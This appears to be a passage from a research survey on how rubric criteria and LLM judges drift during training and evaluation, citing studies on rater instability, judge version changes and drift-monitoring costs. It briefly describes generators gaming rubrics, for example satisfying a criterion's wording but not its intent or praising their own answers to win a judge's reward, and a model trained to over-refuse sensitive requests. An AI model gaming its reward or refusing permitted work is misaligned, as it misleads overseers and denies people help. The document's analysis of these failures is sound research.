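In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reworded their criteria and adjusted the scales after comparing a chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores. Some of these edits may have been attempts to make the criteria clearer to the judge, with no change in what the experts wanted. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) drifted over three rounds of grading and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. They also tended to favor long answers with many references, even when the references were doubtful.

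In a more direct test, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, taken from a published paper, appeared in both rounds without warning. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed.

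Individual ratings were much less stable. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points for the change to clearly exceed measurement error. Yet the researchers gave originality, clarity and the other qualities about the same weight in both rounds. This looks more like people applying stable priorities inconsistently than like a standard moving in one direction.

Such instability can make a system look better than it is. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first ratings and used it to select new AI-generated ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. After the team subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. They conclude that the improvement disappeared, but the interval for the corrected estimate, −0.77 to 0.45, still includes the original gain. The correction relies on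 one noisy rating per person in each round, so it leaves open whether the gain was real.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the share of answers to the fever question that pass the rubric rises from 60% to 100% during training. The criteria writer may have replaced a hard criterion with an easier one, or the judge may be reading the same text differently. For example, the judge might once have required a figure in milligrams to satisfy "gives the dose for the child's weight" but now accept "an amount suited to the child's weight".

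Alternatively, the generator may have learned to give the dose while the criteria and the judge stayed the same. The criterion then no longer separates the answers, but its meaning hasn't changed. This is what training is supposed to achieve, not criteria drift.

Drift can be learning if the new standard serves the original aim better. Adding a penalty for aspirin is learning, because the aim was always safe advice for a child. Accepting a vague dose serves that aim worse, because a parent can't measure out "an amount suited to the child's weight". The change to the proper-noun criterion could be either. Perhaps the participants only ever needed "most" of the names, or perhaps they lowered the standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which, because the answer depends on what the extracted names are for.

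Shan and Shao instead sort drift into intentional and unintentional. Their unintentional example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of training a model on written principles. With too much training, they write, "harmlessness" shifted from avoiding harm to refusing any sensitive request. But the judge may have favored refusals from the start. If so, training changed the generator's answers but not the judge's interpretation of "harmlessness". Intention is also a poor test of quality, since a developer can deliberately add a bad criterion.

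### The survey's drift measure

Shan and Shao define semantic drift as a change in what a criterion means while its text stays the same. To detect it, they propose scoring a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again at step t:

drift = 1 − (correlation between the scores at step t and the scores at the start)

A judge that still ranks the answers the same way has a correlation near 1 and a drift near 0. The survey names three causes of semantic drift: the generator's answers change, the generator learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its intent, or the judge changes. Only a change in the judge can affect this measure, because the stored answers stay the same. With a frozen judge, the measured drift is zero apart from random variation, even if the generator is exploiting every criterion.

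Correlation also misses a uniform shift in scores. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a judge to grade more strictly and had it re-score about 1,500 answers. Helpfulness scores fell by an average of 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 45% stayed the same. The correlation was still 0.90, which gives a drift of just 0.10. A uniform shift does little harm in GRPO, where it cancels out within each group, but it matters if work must reach a fixed score to be accepted.

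The survey cites EvoLM, whose criteria went from general labels to specific expected answers, as evidence of semantic drift. But the survey's own definition of semantic drift excludes changes to the text of the criteria. EvoLM also froze its judge, so the judge could not have changed how it scored the same words.

The example shows that a criteria writer can change its criteria during training, and some evidence suggests that this change was learning. Li and colleagues tested EvoLM's rubrics on fixed answers with known labels, and the same frozen judge picked the best answer more often with the trained model's rubrics than with the untrained model's. Shan and Shao acknowledge that nobody has validated the drift measure itself.

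### A test with five stored answers

Suppose a developer stores five answers to the fever question and has the judge score them on "gives the dose for the child's weight". The judge passes three at step 100 and all five at step 500. The answers and the criterion are the same, so the difference must come from the judge. Scoring the set several times at each step would show whether the difference is random variation.

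The survey's formula fails in this case because a correlation is undefined unless both sets of scores vary, and the judge passed all five answers. If the judge had passed four answers, including the original three, the correlation would be 0.61 and the drift 0.39. Recording how many answers pass and which verdicts changed is therefore useful.

When the judge is frozen and the criteria change, the developer can score the same five answers under the old and new criteria. If both change, the developer needs saved copies of each to test all four combinations. Suppose the new criterion also requires the interval between doses:

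| | Judge from step 100 | Judge from step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion from step 100 | 3 of 5 pass | 5 of 5 pass |
| Criterion from step 500 | 2 of 5 pass | 4 of 5 pass |

The later judge passes two more answers than the earlier one under either criterion, and one fewer answer passes under the new criterion with either judge. The scores from the system in use rise from three to four, and on their own they don't reveal these two opposing changes. The table doesn't show which standard is right, and a pediatrician would have to grade the five answers to determine that.

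In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a system for evaluating emotional-support chatbots that started with seven scoring dimensions and added four of its own. They then re-scored the original answers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, changing only the rubric. On a 1-to-10 scale for "advice restraint" (knowing when not to give advice), GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1 with the original rubric and 2.53 points below with the longer one.

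The main finding therefore still held after the change. But the system never rewords an existing dimension, so the test mostly shows that four additions didn't disturb the scoring of an old one. It provides little evidence about whether the additions belong in the rubric. The system accepts a change if it raises the product of four quantities: how well the dimensions separate models, how consistent the scores are, how well they carry over to new scenarios, and how little the dimensions overlap. None of these quantities reflects whether a dimension matters to the people using the chatbot.

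### When the judge itself changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals under the same instructions. The table covers 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Its last column subtracts the average turnover when a single version scores the proposals twice.

| Judges | Average change, in standard deviations | Top 30% replaced | Beyond repeat scoring |
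|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Qwen mostly became more lenient with weak and strong proposals alike, which a developer can partly correct by adjusting the scores. Gemma's average score hardly changed, but it became stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. No single adjustment can undo that, so the developer would have to re-score everything or keep the old judge.

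The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which makes its scores useless for ranking them. It still wrote a different rationale for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from flawed ones, so the failure was in turning that assessment into a number. Much of Mistral's 59% turnover isn't due to the change of version, however, because its rankings were already unstable when the same version scored the proposals twice.

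These are switches between released models, but a judge trained alongside its generator, like RARO's critic, also becomes a new version with every update.

A judge that runs on a company's servers can change without notice. *QuantiBias* (2026) re-scored 150 stored answers after a day and found that a Gemini judge's labels had changed, although the researchers had changed nothing. A Claude judge's decisions matched its earlier ones 95.3% of the time. Such changes may not be common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection, and rejected its hypothesis that the judges would drift silently.

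Conversely, a judge's verdicts can stay the same when the text of the criteria changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but the result suggests that revising a criterion can leave the rewards largely unchanged.

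### What can expose drift, and at what cost

Stored answers are the cheapest reference. At the prices in Li's paper, re-scoring 200 of them costs about 31 cents. Li also simulated continuous monitoring, in which the current judge regularly re-scores stored answers that people have already graded. With 200 stored answers and one re-scored for every five new items, the monitor detected a real but subtle change of judge in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. With 50 stored answers and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

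But a stored set can't show how the judge treats something the set doesn't contain. If the generator starts praising its own answers at step 400, answers saved at step 100 won't show that the judge rewards this self-praise. The set can also give a misleading estimate of how much the judge's strictness has changed. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on 48 selected proposals and 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. Adding recent answers to the set would help, as long as the old ones remain for comparison.

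Human grades can show whether a new reading is better or worse, but experts have to spend time grading whenever new kinds of answers appear. The ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected suggest that a single grade is unreliable, so a developer needs several graders or repeated items. Grades can also become outdated, as the advice to give children aspirin did. Li recommends regrading stored answers from time to time.

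An independent judge can score new answers at every checkpoint, as the panel does when Mahmoud and colleagues measure the exploitation rate. This takes a second set of model calls, and the independent judge may also change or make the same mistakes as the training judge. Running the same judge twice is a poor substitute, because a judge can be highly consistent and still disagree with the others. In Huang and colleagues' data, scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

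Agreement between judges isn't enough either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models evaluate other models without human or task-based evidence, a shared preference for fluency over accuracy can grow instead of being corrected.
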